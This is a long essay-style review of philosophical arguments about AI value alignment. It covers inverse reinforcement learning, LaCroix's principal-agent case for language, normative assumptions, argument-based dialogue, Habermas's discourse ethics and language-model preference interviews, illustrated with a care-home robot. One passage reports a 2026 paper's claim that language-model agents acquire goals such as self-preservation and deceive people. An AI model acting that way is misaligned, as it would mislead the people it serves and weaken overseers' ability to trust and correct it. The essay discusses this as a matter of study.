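Honest behaviour can mislead the machine too. If p is 0.4, stealing is worth only 20, so the same shopper pays. Someone who would never steal also pays, and an observer in that shop cannot tell them apart. A robot that learned from the first shopper would steal in a shop with no guard. To distinguish the shoppers, the observer could watch both in such a shop or ask them why they paid, though the would-be thief has an obvious reason to lie.

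Arnold and colleagues propose to fix this by storing norms explicitly, as statements in logic, and letting the machine maximise its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. One norm could be that you must not leave the shop while holding something you have not paid for. An agent with this norm buys the trinket at any value of p. It can also cite the norm when someone asks what it is doing, and a person can change the norm without retraining the whole system.

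People could teach the machine these norms in ordinary language, since software could already translate spoken instructions into logic. But Arnold and colleagues also suggest that a machine could infer norms from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They therefore argue against relying on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone, which is a weaker claim than saying that machines must learn values through language.

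### Norms that depend on the past

Norms that depend on what happened earlier cause a further problem for IRL. Suppose two residents take turns choosing the afternoon's music. Each day the robot finds them both waiting at the same table, and it should ask whoever did not choose last time.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. For any such function, there is an optimal policy that always does the same thing in the same state. If a machine should alternate between asking two residents, that policy would ask the same one every day and be wrong half the time. Arnold and colleagues make this argument for an abstract case with three states, in which two norms require an agent to alternate between two actions, and no such reward function makes alternating the only optimal behaviour.

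A designer can solve the problem by adding who chose last to the description of the state. But a description that allowed for every conceivable norm would have to include the agent's whole history. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, so it could not apply what it had learned. Someone has to decide which parts of the past matter. IRL provides no way to do this, but either resident could settle it by saying, "We take turns."

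### LaCroix's argument from delegation

The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that "linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment". He accepts that simple signals are enough to align simple values, and limits his claim to agents with complex aims in complex environments. He also accepts that language is not sufficient, since people who share a language often fail to align their values. Even if his argument does not prove that language is necessary, he thinks it at least shows that language is highly valuable.

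The argument begins with how people pass on values. Children are agents with human-level intelligence whose values may differ from their parents' and whom their parents can only partly control. Parents use language to teach them norms and goals. Research on human evolution suggests that language and complex cooperation developed together. People with less in common have to spell more out to each other, and a machine may have very little in common with the people around it.

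LaCroix then argues that value alignment is a principal-agent problem. Economists use this term for the difficulties that arise when one party, the principal, gets another, the agent, to act on its behalf. A care-home manager is a principal when employing a night carer or putting a robot in the common room.

His next premise is that these problems come from unequal information, not from conflicting values as such. Suppose the night carer would rather sleep than check on the residents, and would need an extra £20 to make the rounds willingly. If the manager can see what happens at night, a contract that pays £21 for making the rounds and nothing for missing them solves the problem, even though the carer still doesn't care about the rounds. If the manager can't see, the carer can sleep and claim the money. LaCroix relies here on the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (2002),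 who show that when the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls the agent perfectly, whatever the agent wants.

Private information can take several forms. A job applicant knows more about their own skills than the employer does, and an insured driver can take risks that the insurer never sees. Sometimes both parties know what happened, but no court could verify it, so one of them can safely deny it.

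Things can also go wrong when both parties want the same thing. In LaCroix's example, one player picks a number and the other guesses it, and both win if the guess is right. With ten numbers to choose from, they will lose nine times out of ten unless the first player can tell the second the number. LaCroix concludes that conflicting values are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, whereas unequal information is both.

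The last premise is that language can carry information in as much detail as anyone needs because it is compositional, meaning that the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and how they are combined. The resident can say that she leaves at four on weekdays unless her daughter is travelling, in which case she would like to stay, but not if it is the brass band. The robot may never have encountered this combination of conditions, but it could interpret the sentence if it had learned the words and the grammar. LaCroix argues that as the gap in information becomes more complex, the means of communication must become richer, so complex cases of alignment require language.

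### The argument from fixed objectives

LaCroix also argues from the history of AI. Early systems followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, which worked on simple tasks but failed in messier settings because nobody could write a rule for every contingency. Machine learning did better by letting systems learn their own rules from data. But programmers still specify the objective function, the quantity that training is meant to increase or reduce. LaCroix therefore expects fixed objectives to fail as fixed rules did. Values change, he argues, so a machine needs a way to keep receiving information about them.

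Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) seems to be an exception, since it learns the objective from behaviour. LaCroix replies that too many reward functions fit the same behaviour, that people do not behave optimally, and that behaviour is only a proxy for values. Language is also much faster, which matters when the stakes are high and a machine may not be able to wait until it has watched someone make enough choices.

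The comparison with early AI also weakens LaCroix's argument. He explains that machine learning succeeded partly because it captured knowledge that people have but find hard to put into words. If some of what people value is also hard to put into words, they will leave it out when they describe their values, and a machine might learn more by watching them. A good nurse, for example, may know when a resident wants company without being able to explain how. LaCroix's argument shows that objectives need to be flexible, but not that language is the only way to make them so.

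### Language models and understanding

LaCroix did not think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had solved the problem. In 2024, he argued that they were impressive at producing well-formed text but did not understand any of it, and that their users supplied the meaning. He was also unimpressed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, because he thought it made models useful enough to sell without necessarily aligning them.

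But he also says that nothing in his argument requires more than a functional understanding of language. By that standard, a robot understands well enough if it moves the music when it hears about the four o'clock call and moves it back when the daughter changes jobs, whether or not it has any inner comprehension. Language models have become far more capable since he wrote, so his doubts about their understanding are now a weaker reason to think they cannot pass such a test.

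LaCroix adds that if a future model did show understanding and was better aligned as a result, this would support his claim. That is reasonable, but such a model would support the weaker claim just as much. To test the stronger claim, someone would have to find a complex system that was well aligned without language.

### Necessary or only very useful

The premises do not show that language is necessary. If unequal information causes misalignment, and language can remove any such inequality, then language is one way to solve the problem. To conclude that it is the only way, LaCroix would also need to show that nothing else can carry enough information.

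Systems other than natural language can also convey a great deal of information. The logic that Arnold and colleagues use for norms is compositional, and so are programming languages. Even twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between more than a million possibilities. LaCroix could count all of these as languages, but he says that by linguistic communication he means roughly natural language.

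Natural language does let people raise subjects the designers didn't think to ask about, and this advantage is hard to replace. Whoever writes the twenty yes-or-no questions may leave out the telephone, but a resident who can speak freely can bring it up herself. This is a strong practical reason to let people talk, but it depends on gaps in the designers' knowledge and doesn't show that other signals couldn't carry the same information.

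People who cannot speak are a harder case for the claim, because nursing-home staff still learn some of these residents' preferences by watching them. LaCroix could reply that these preferences are simple, or that staff use language to discuss a resident with each other and with her family. In the second reply, language still has a role, but the resident takes no part in the conversation.

### Whether the result about contracts applies to machines

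The premise about unequal information depends heavily on the result about contracts. LaCroix notes that this result can be proved within an economic model, but that one might question whether it holds in the real world. It is also doubtful whether it holds for machines.

LaCroix builds on a comparison from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019). *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* treats an AI system's reward function as the equivalent of a contract. The ideal contract specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. To write one, the parties must have equal information, must have thought of everything that could matter, and must be able to write it all down and enforce it at no cost.

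Real contracts fall short of this because people fail to foresee some situations or decide that others are not worth the effort of writing terms for. Reward functions fall short for the same reasons. If neither the manager nor the robot has thought of the telephone, neither knows more about it than the other, but the robot will still play the music at the wrong time.

The resident does know about the telephone, but she is not the principal, because she did not buy the robot or give it any task. An argument about a principal and an agent doesn't show that the robot must talk to her or her daughter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define misalignment more broadly, to include the welfare of others whom the system affects, but this takes the problem beyond a contract between two parties.

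A contract works on the night carer partly because the carer already wants money. A machine's designers have to create its motivation through training, and LaCroix acknowledges that a system may behave badly even when its designers have specified the objective well. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that agents built on language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and are willing to deceive people. It treats misaligned goals and unequal information as two parts of the problem. Under LaCroix's own definition, the alignment problem can arise from either one, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that misaligned values alone are not enough to cause it. Language would not remove the difficulty, because a machine whose goals lead it to deceive people can do so in words.

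Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a different lesson from the comparison. Human contracts always have gaps, and they work because people share customs, laws and courts that fill the gaps, as well as a language. A carer whose contract says to bring drinks at three knows not to wake a resident who is asleep. A robot would need to know this too, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that can fill gaps in its instructions as people do. Conversation could teach the robot some of these customs, but nobody could list them all in advance.

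### Whether speech escapes the theorem

LaCroix's reply to IRL assumes that asking people provides something that their behaviour does not. But speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner, applies to what people say as well as to everything else they do.

Suppose the robot asks the resident why she leaves, and she says that she phones her daughter and enjoys the calls. Her answer fits two explanations. The obvious one is that she enjoys the calls and is telling the truth. The opposite one is that she dreads them and would much rather say so, but reliably does and says whatever is worst for her. Asking whether she is being honest doesn't help, because a "yes" would also fit both.

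The online essay *Normative assumptions* considers whether a machine could learn to recognise which answers to trust. Researchers might train it on a large set of statements that people had labelled as honest or misleading. But the labels are also things that people say, so the machine would need to know which labels to trust. If one group makes the statements and another labels them, the machine uses the second group's opinions and biases to judge what the first group says.

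People can also be wrong about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A person's account of which of her actions were mistakes may therefore depend on how the conversation went.

When a robot believes what the resident says she wants, it makes the normative assumption that what people sincerely say about their wishes is usually true. No observation could confirm this without relying on some similar assumption. Choosing to trust her words therefore partly means deciding what will count as her wishes.

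The theorem applies to speech too, but speech still has considerable advantages. One is that people already make this assumption about each other. It is plausibly one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people must share, and a robot that makes it at least interprets people in a way they would recognise.

The assumption also strongly affects what an algorithm infers. For example, an algorithm that treats all mistakes as random would misread the resident's missed Thursday calls. If the robot asks about them, she can say, "I always forget it's five on Thursdays." A robot that trusts her then learns what she wants and what mistake she is making, without needing a psychological theory of forgetfulness.

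People can also explain when the assumption fails. The resident might say that she always praises the music when the nurse who chose it is in the room. The robot has to trust this statement too, but it can now discount some of her other statements. It could not learn from her behaviour alone which parts of that behaviour to ignore.

Even people can find it difficult to decide what to ignore. *Normative assumptions* describes three experiments in which someone offers more or less money for the same product. In the first, the person has just heard a random high or low number. In the second, the seller has complimented or insulted them. The third is the same as the second, except that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The essay classes the effect of the random number as a bias, the response to public treatment as perfectly rational, and the response to the private insult as somewhere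 in between. The change in behaviour could be the same size in all three, so the classification depends on what people think should matter.

The essay therefore suggests that researchers first identify the emotions and personal stories that people consider important, and train a machine to recognise them. The machine would then use these categories to interpret people's answers and ask its own questions. The method still relies on human answers throughout, as the essay acknowledges, and different cultures would choose different categories. In defence of the method, the essay argues that some human answers are more useful than others, and that people may be better at saying what matters to them than at labelling each statement true or false.

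### Dialogue as joint inquiry

A machine that relies on what people say needs a way to handle conflicting reasons. In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) propose using formal models of argument for this. They recommend inquiry, in which a person and a machine work out together what follows from their combined knowledge, whereas most earlier work on such models concerned persuasion, in which each side tries to win. In an inquiry, both can contribute to a single argument, and either can attack their own arguments.

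An argument in these models is a chain of reasoning from premises to a claim. Two arguments attack each other if their claims contradict. An attacking argument defeats its target unless it ranks below the target in an agreed order of preference. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out several ways to decide which arguments to accept. In the most cautious one, an argument is justified if nothing defeats it, or if other justified arguments defeat every argument that defeats it.

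Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that is helping someone plan a week's holiday. It finds two beach resorts, in Dubai and Miami, that fit the traveller's budget and tastes. The traveller prefers Miami. The assistant asks why, and the traveller cites a report by Amnesty International on unethical labour practices in Dubai. This gives three arguments:

| Argument | Claim and reason | Arguments that defeat it |
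|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Go to Dubai, because it fits the budget and tastes | Miami, Labour |
| Miami | Go to Miami, because it fits the budget and tastes | Dubai |
| Labour | Do not go to Dubai, because Amnesty reports unethical labour practices there | none |

Before the traveller mentions the report, there are only the first two arguments, and neither is justified because each defeats the other. Nothing defeats the Labour argument, so it is justified as soon as the traveller makes it. It defeats the Dubai argument, which was the only argument against Miami, so the Miami argument is now justified too.

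New information can reverse the result. If the assistant found that the report was out of date and conditions had improved, the Labour argument would fail and the deadlock would return. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because learning more can remove a conclusion as well as add one.

By asking "why?", the assistant also learns something it can reuse. The traveller's preference for Miami over Dubai would not help with a choice between Lisbon and Athens, but the reason for it reveals a value, concern for how workers are treated, that could affect every later trip.

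The machine would decide what to ask by using argument schemes, which are templates for common patterns of reasoning. In one scheme, a person argues that in certain circumstances an action will achieve a goal and so promote a value. The scheme has sixteen critical questions, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action harms some other value. The traveller's point about labour answers the question about harm to another value. If the traveller had called Dubai's labour practices unethical without citing the report, the assistant would have asked for evidence and would not have counted the argument until the traveller supplied it.

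People can also resolve conflicts by ranking one argument above another, and the machine can ask them to justify the ranking. In a second example, a user proposes banning abortion because all humans have a right to life, and the system raises a woman's right to choose. The user replies that the right to life takes precedence, so only her argument now defeats the other. When the system asks why, her claim is no longer established until she gives a reason. If she supports the death penalty, the system can point out the inconsistency, and she might narrow her principle to exclude people who have killed. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say that the system should help her explore the reasoning, not persuade her of a particular view.

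Their paper proposes a research plan and does not report a working system. In early trials, they found that language models could identify the scheme behind an argument and explain their choice, but had trouble telling similar schemes apart, as human annotators also do. Researchers had already built some formal dialogues that handle incomplete arguments and others that handle reasoning about preferences, but had not yet combined the two.

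Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues aim for a mathematical guarantee that a dialogue establishes a claim if and only if the claim follows from the beliefs the participants have contributed. They expect this to hold when everyone is honest and makes every relevant point the rules allow, which they consider a reasonable assumption for people trying to reach a decision together. The guarantee would cover the step from the traveller's stated reasons to the choice of Miami. It would not reveal if the traveller had never thought about labour conditions and was hoping to see a former partner there.

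## Discourse ethics and the argument from intersubjective experience

In the arguments for language so far, people talk to a machine because they know something it does not, so a robot that could read the care-home resident's mind would not need to ask her anything. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gave discussion a larger role. He held that a rule is right only if the people it affects could agree to it in a fair discussion. Knowing everyone's wishes would therefore not entitle the robot, or anyone else, to settle the rules for them.

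### The discourse principle and the principle of universalization

Habermas and his colleague Karl-Otto Apel called their theory discourse ethics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains, people usually rely on shared understandings, but when someone disputes one, they can stop and hold a "discourse," a conversation in which they exchange reasons and each tries to convince all the others.

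Suppose the care-home manager proposes letting the robot record when each resident comes and goes, so that it can learn what the residents like. The resident objects that she did not move in to be watched. Anyone who wants the rule must defend it to her, and two principles specify what a successful defence must achieve.

Under the discourse principle (D), a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it while taking part in a rational discussion. Under the principle of universalization (U), they should examine the norm's consequences. In the later version of (U), a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable consequences for each person's interests and values if people generally followed it. An earlier version also required them to prefer these consequences to those of any known alternative.

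(U) is more demanding than a vote. Twenty residents who like the robot's suggestions could outvote one who hates being watched, but under (U) the manager needs reasons that that resident could accept too.

Habermas first hoped to derive (U) from rules that anyone who argues must already accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone thinks the derivation works, and he came to present (U) as a hypothesis instead. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib proposed dropping (U) and defending (D) with openly moral premises about respect and reciprocity.

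Other critics called the derivation circular because it seems to assume the equality it is meant to establish. *Communicative Ethics* (Habermas, 1998) replies that the rules of argument are not yet moral rules. Letting someone speak in a debate does not commit you to treating her as an equal afterwards. This answers the charge of circularity but makes it harder to see how rules for debating could produce a moral principle without other premises.

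### The ideal speech situation

Habermas borrowed a list of rules for discourse from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. A residents' meeting about the robot could break any of them:

| Rule | How the meeting could break it |
|---|---|
| Anyone able to speak and act may take part | The manager invites only the relatives who pay the fees |
| Anyone may question any claim or make a new one | The agenda covers how long to keep the records, but not whether to keep them |
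| Anyone may express attitudes, wishes and needs | The chair accepts complaints about cost but not about feeling watched |
| No outside or inner pressure may stop people using these rights | A resident says nothing because she depends on the nurse for her bath |

Participants must also mean what they say and, when asked, either justify it or explain why they won't. Habermas called a discussion that met all such conditions an ideal speech situation.

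No real meeting fully satisfies these rules, but Habermas argues that people in earnest discussion still assume that they hold. He identifies the rules by checking what a speaker cannot deny without self-contradiction. Someone who says "It is raining but I don't believe it" undermines their own assertion. Similarly, a manager who boasts that he convinced the residents by keeping the critics out of the room has not convinced them in the ordinary sense. Habermas does not claim that this test justifies the rules.

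### Why one person's reasoning is not enough

Immanuel Kant tested a moral rule by asking whether you could want everyone to follow it. The manager could apply this test alone. Habermas calls such reasoning monological and gives several reasons why it cannot replace a discussion with the people concerned.

Imagination has limits. Kant assumed that anyone could mentally take anyone else's place, but Habermas thinks this works only if people lead fairly similar lives. For example, a manager who has never feared surveillance sees a record of comings and goings as a convenience. She could spend all afternoon imagining herself in the place of a resident who grew up among police informers without discovering that the resident may find the record intolerable.

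People can also misdescribe their own interests. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) quotes Habermas as saying that the terms in which people see their interests must be open to criticism by others. A resident might say she wants independence, and a friend might reply that she is really afraid of being a nuisance. The values people use to interpret their needs come from shared traditions, so in Habermas's view nobody can revise them alone.

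Finally, the manager cannot accept or reject the rule for anyone else. Even if she correctly guesses that the residents would accept it, they have not convinced one another and do not know that they agree.

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead had already proposed that a person making a moral judgement should take the position of everyone affected. Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, turns this private exercise into a public one, in which everyone takes everyone else's position at the same time and anyone whose position has been misunderstood can object.

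### How agreement can help make a norm valid

Habermas thinks that when people accept a norm for good reasons in a fair discussion, their acceptance helps make it valid. In his view, they partly discover a good rule and partly make one, and they can regard themselves as its authors. Agreement can be evidence for a factual claim, but it doesn't help make the claim true. If everyone in the home agrees that the daughter phones at four, but she phones at five, they are all wrong.

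This is the main difference from the case for language. LaCroix's argument, for instance, requires only a channel that carries enough information, so a better channel could replace conversation. But if agreement helps to make a norm valid, even a robot that could read the residents' minds could not replace their agreement.

But (D) requires only that people *could* agree. If a machine could perfectly predict what the residents would accept after a fair discussion, it could seemingly identify which norms pass the test without a discussion taking place. The philosopher Christopher McMahon makes a similar point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes a weak reading of (U), in which people judge the norm independently and their judgements happen to coincide, from a strong reading, in which they make a single judgement together.

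On the weak reading, the robot could interview the residents one at a time and compare their answers, but on the strong reading it would have to bring them together. McMahon thinks that Habermas intends the strong reading and that this reading is incoherent. If everyone suspends judgement until the others have given theirs, nobody has a reason to judge first. And if a norm is valid only while everyone agrees, anyone who breaks it also abolishes it, and so cannot be criticised for doing wrong.

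The objection about breaking norms seems weaker, since a resident can secretly switch off the recorder and still think the rule fair. The objection about suspending judgement is harder to answer, but people can form a view, hear the others and then revise it. Discussion therefore has a more modest role than Habermas's boldest statements suggest. It is the best available way to find out what people could accept, and it makes the result their own decision, which a correct prediction would not.

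### Learning what matters by living with people

Another argument concerns how people learn what matters to each other, whether or not they are debating a rule. It appeals to intersubjective experience, the experience people share through common practices and mutual understanding.

Habermas makes parts of this argument. He argues that people become individuals by growing up among others, and that nobody can maintain an identity alone. The resident's closeness to her daughter grew out of decades of calls, quarrels and visits, so it is not a private taste, and someone who wants to understand it has to understand the relationship. Habermas adds that the social world, unlike the physical one, is accessible only to those who take part in it. When the telephone does not ring on Tuesday, an observer can log the missing call, but a family member may know that the daughter is still annoyed about Sunday.

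People gain this kind of knowledge by testing their understanding of someone and being corrected. A new nurse imagines herself in a resident's place, decides Sundays must be lonely, and comes to sit with her. The resident says she likes Sundays because they are quiet. After a year of such corrections, the nurse knows things the resident could not have listed at the start. Corrections can also be nonverbal. A resident who cannot speak may turn away from a spoon, and a nurse who knows her well can tell whether she is full or dislikes the soup.

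According to this argument, neither watching people nor sending them questionnaires is enough for a robot to learn their values. It would also have to act on its understanding of them, over a long time, in a setting where they can object.

The argument describes well how humans learn, but it doesn't show that a machine must learn the same way. A language model trained on accounts of many families might infer why the telephone did not ring. Living together doesn't guarantee understanding either, since people sometimes misunderstand their spouses even after forty years of marriage. The nurse still needs a normative assumption to count a resident's turned head as a refusal, however long she has known the resident.

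### A phenomenological approach to value alignment

Phenomenology is the philosophical study of lived experience. *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values* (Han, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) applies two theories from this tradition to AI. The philosopher Max Scheler's theory of material values holds that people encounter values through feeling before they reason about them. The theory of technological mediation holds that technologies help shape what people experience and do. *The Ethics of Supernumerary Robotic Limbs. An Enactivist Approach* quotes this second theory's main proponent, Peter-Paul Verbeek, who calls technologies "morally charged" because they organise people's relations with the world.

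Even if the robot made no mistakes, it would change what it means for a resident to stay in her room. Once it goes round at four inviting everyone to the music, if she stays there to rest, she is also turning down an invitation. If the designers had asked about her values before the robot arrived, she could not have told them how this would feel.

Han and colleagues conclude that one can define a finite set of human values and adapt it to the stable tasks an AI system will perform. For the care-home robot, the set might include comfort, company and privacy. They also suggest that technological mediation can help designers and users align their values.

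This requires much less of a machine than sharing people's lives would. The robot needs to know only the values relevant to bringing drinks and playing music, and does not need a full understanding of what makes a life go well. But a finite list of values does not determine what the robot should do when two of them conflict, as company and privacy do whenever it knocks on someone's door.

### Principles that need interpretation

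Razeghi (2026) takes up that difficulty in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, drawing on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and especially on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. In this tradition, readers approach a text with expectations formed by their own time and upbringing. They interpret each part in light of what they expect the whole to mean, then revise that expectation as the parts surprise them. Razeghi argues that a principle such as "avoid harm" works the same way, because what it requires becomes definite only in a particular case.

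Some of the evidence comes from Buyl and colleagues' work on the data that developers use to train language models. An annotator, either a person or another model, applies a list of principles to choose between two replies. Sometimes all the relevant principles favour the same reply, but in a large share of cases they conflict or none is decisive, so the annotator has to use discretion. The label records only which reply the annotator chose. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when the principles all favoured the same reply.

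Razeghi wants AI systems, or the people who train them, to adapt general principles to the context, reconsider earlier judgements as a conversation reveals new conflicts, and record why one principle overrode another. Suppose the daughter asks the robot whether her mother left her room today. Answering would help the daughter, but it may intrude on her mother's privacy. The robot could ask the mother what she wants her daughter to know, record her reason, and ask again after she has been in hospital.

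By the same reasoning, many tests cannot measure how often a model would ask a question instead of answering, because they use pairs of replies written in advance. Razeghi gives a mathematical bound on how wrong such a test can be about a model. The bound depends on how much the prepared replies differ from those the model would produce.

Razeghi's argument shows that someone must exercise judgement, but not that the people affected must take part. A judge can interpret a statute alone and publish the reasons. Razeghi describes alignment as a continuing conversation that includes stakeholders, but we need a principle like (D) to explain why they have a right to be included. Habermas agrees that no norm contains the rules for its own application, and says that people still have to work out how to apply a norm after they have justified it.

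### Unequal discussions and lasting disagreement

Residents depend on staff for food and medicine, so a meeting about the robot will never be a discussion among equals. Habermas concedes that discourse cannot create the conditions it needs. Often the institutions are missing, people have had no chance to learn how to argue their case, or poverty and abuse make the idea of a discussion among equals absurd.

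Habermas's rules still provide a standard for judging real discussions. A manager who notices that one resident never speaks can offer her a private conversation or an advocate from outside the home. But someone has to make such changes before a fair discussion can take place, so they must act without the agreement that would justify the changes. Habermas acknowledges that this is a serious problem for political action.

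Even a fair discussion may not end in agreement. Habermas reduces this problem by requiring universal agreement only on questions of justice, which concern what is equally in everyone's interest. When only particular interests are at stake, as with the timing of the music, a compromise reached by a fair procedure is enough. Questions about how to live well are for particular communities with shared values.

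Critics including Benhabib and Hilary Putnam reply that he cannot keep these questions apart. For example, the dispute about the robot's records may be a question of justice, about what a home owes its residents, or a question of how to live, about how much safety is worth giving up to be left alone. The residents may also disagree about which kind of question it is.

Disagreement is also a problem for existing ways of training AI. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, the research group MINT's summary of a 2025 article by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, covers three: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human feedback, and training a model to follow written principles. Schuster and Kilov argue that when reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial output is right, or enough political legitimacy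 to impose it.

The robot has to either play the music at four o'clock or leave it off, even if philosophers haven't settled the question. The home could adopt a temporary rule that is easy to reverse and that any resident can reopen. This would be a fair way to live with disagreement, although the rule would not be valid in Habermas's sense.

### Those who cannot speak

(D) applies to everyone a norm might affect, but the rules of discourse admit only those who can speak and act. They therefore exclude infants, animals, future people and some residents with advanced dementia. Habermas admits that it is hard to say how discourse ethics should respond to the suffering of "mute creatures". He also asks whether it is obscene to expect the dead victims of past injustice to consent to norms that suit people who benefited from it.

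When some of the people affected cannot take part in a discussion, the usual answer is that someone must speak for them. Habermas has to let participants imagine themselves in the position of people who are absent, since no discussion could include everyone affected. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he can then no longer claim that actual dialogue gives better knowledge. If two people may discuss a norm on behalf of everyone else, including the unborn, their conversation hardly differs from one person thinking carefully alone.

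Two advocates can correct each other, which one advocate alone can't do. If a daughter says that her mother always hated crowds, a nurse can reply that the mother now smiles whenever the common room fills up. The mother can't correct either of them in words, so the only check she can provide on what they say for her is her behaviour, which advocates for future people can't observe.

### Agreements that are unjust

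A community can also agree on something wrong. Suppose the residents decide unanimously that a woman with dementia who sings all day must stay out of the common room. In this case, Habermas can readily answer that the agreement fails (D), because she is affected and nobody has spoken for her.

The case is harder if she was at the meeting and agreed because people had told her all her life that she was a nuisance. Habermas could say that inner pressure had stopped her from speaking freely, or that others should have challenged her description of her own needs. He also treats any agreement as fallible, so people can reopen it when someone finds a better argument.

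These replies keep the theory from justifying injustice, but they make it less useful as a guide. Every real discussion involves some pressure and leaves someone out, so no actual agreement can prove that a norm is valid. People who suspect that an agreement is unjust usually do so because of its result, and then look for the flaw in the discussion. This suggests that they already have some idea of justice that did not come from the discussion.

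### Whether a language model can take part

Some researchers treat AI systems as partners in such discussions. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, for example, propose a form of joint inquiry in which a person and an AI system build and attack arguments together. Monti denies that chatbots can be partners in Habermas's sense. He calls them "linguistic machines" that perform very well in conversation but are not communicative agents.

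Monti's argument begins with Habermas's account of what speakers do when they try to reach an understanding. They claim that what they say is true, appropriate given the norms they share, and sincerely meant. Each claim depends on a relation that Monti thinks a chatbot lacks. In his view, it has no experience of the world against which to check facts, it does not live among people as one of them, and it has no inner states to be sincere about, so when it says that it cares, the words are a product of its design.

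Monti adds that communicative agents can reflect on the norms they follow and change them for good reasons. If developers ban certain words, a chatbot cannot use them, contest the ban or revise it. He accepts that chatbots adapt to what users tell them, and that better explanations of their outputs would bring them closer to real dialogue. But he thinks a user persuaded by a chatbot has not reached an agreement with anyone.

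The point about truth is the least secure. A robot can check whether the radio is on, and a language model working as an agent can test its claim about a program by running it. The point about contesting norms also needs qualifying, because a chatbot can argue against a restriction even though only its developers can lift it, and a nurse also follows rules she cannot change, although she can resign.

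Sincerity is more difficult. Habermas judges it by whether people's actions match what they say about themselves, a test an observer could also apply to a machine. Many language models might fail it, since Monti cites studies in which the values they express change with the language and context of the question. But Monti also requires subjective states, and he assumes that the models have none. Readers who consider that an open question will find this step less convincing.

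Monti's strongest point may be about social relations. The robot will not grow old in the home, lose its privacy or depend on a nurse. If it has no interests that the recording rule affects, then under (D) it has no say over whether the rule is valid. It can still contribute, because a good argument is no worse for coming from a machine, as long as the residents can examine it and accept or reject it themselves.

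### A participant or an instrument

Treating a machine as a participant therefore means giving it claims of its own, which the others must answer and which might count towards the outcome. People can instead use it as an instrument to help them understand one another, while the claims and the decision remain theirs. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Value alignment as a Sustainable Co-Learning Process* describes a plan for such an instrument, a conversational agent that would help stakeholders map out their values, say how much each one matters, and compare them with other people's. A system named after Habermas likewise drafts statements for groups of people who disagree.

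Most of Monti's argument does not rule out the robot serving as an instrument, because an instrument does not need to be a communicative agent. The robot could tell the manager that three residents object to being recorded at night but not during the day, and the residents could say whether it had understood them. It could also carry messages between people who are too shy or too ill to attend the meeting.

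But Monti's worry about influence also applies to instruments. He borrows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which people whose values are rich or still forming adopt an institution's ready-made expression of those values and let it take over their thinking. Nguyen was mainly concerned with simplified measures, such as scores. Monti argues that a language model can have the same effect without simplifying much, because it adapts its wording to each person.

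If the robot keeps summarising what residents say as a wish for "engagement", the staff may start to plan for engagement, and the residents may begin to describe their own afternoons that way. The woman who wanted to talk to her daughter would then appear in the records with low engagement at four o'clock. Monti regards this as a form of domination when the company or government behind the system chooses the vocabulary and the people who use it have no say. Letting residents correct the robot's summaries would help, but only if they notice the word is wrong before they start using it themselves.

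## Language models that interview a person to learn their preferences

Someone has to talk with residents for them to correct what a robot has learned about them, and few care homes could spare a nurse to discuss every choice the robot makes. Older software could ask only the questions its designers had written, but language models can write a new question after each answer. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether a machine learns more about a person from such interviews than from labels or written instructions.

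### Four ways to specify what you want

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) classifies methods for learning a person's preferences along two axes. The first is whether the method is interactive, with later questions depending on earlier answers, or passive, with the person supplying everything at once. The second is whether the person labels examples or uses her own words.

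| | She labels examples | She uses her own words |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Supervised learning: she marks a set of articles as interesting or not | Prompting: she writes a paragraph about what she likes to read |
| Interactive | Active learning: the machine uses her earlier marks to pick the next article | Generative active task elicitation: a language model asks a new question after each answer |

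Li and colleagues introduced the last of these methods, which they shorten to GATE, to deal with ambiguity that the others leave. Someone who says she likes articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or want to improve her own serve. If she marks a few tennis articles as interesting, those labels still don't show whether she would enjoy a satire about tennis. In an interview, she can answer questions about both.

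Interviews take up people's time, so Li and colleagues define the best method as the one that minimises, on average over people,

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s)).

Here f is the way the person judges cases, and s is the record the method produces, such as a set of labels or a transcript. C(s) is the effort she put into producing it, for example the number of words she typed. The machine uses the record to predict her judgements, f̂(s), and A measures how far the predictions differ from what she would have said. The weights α and β set how much effort and error count.

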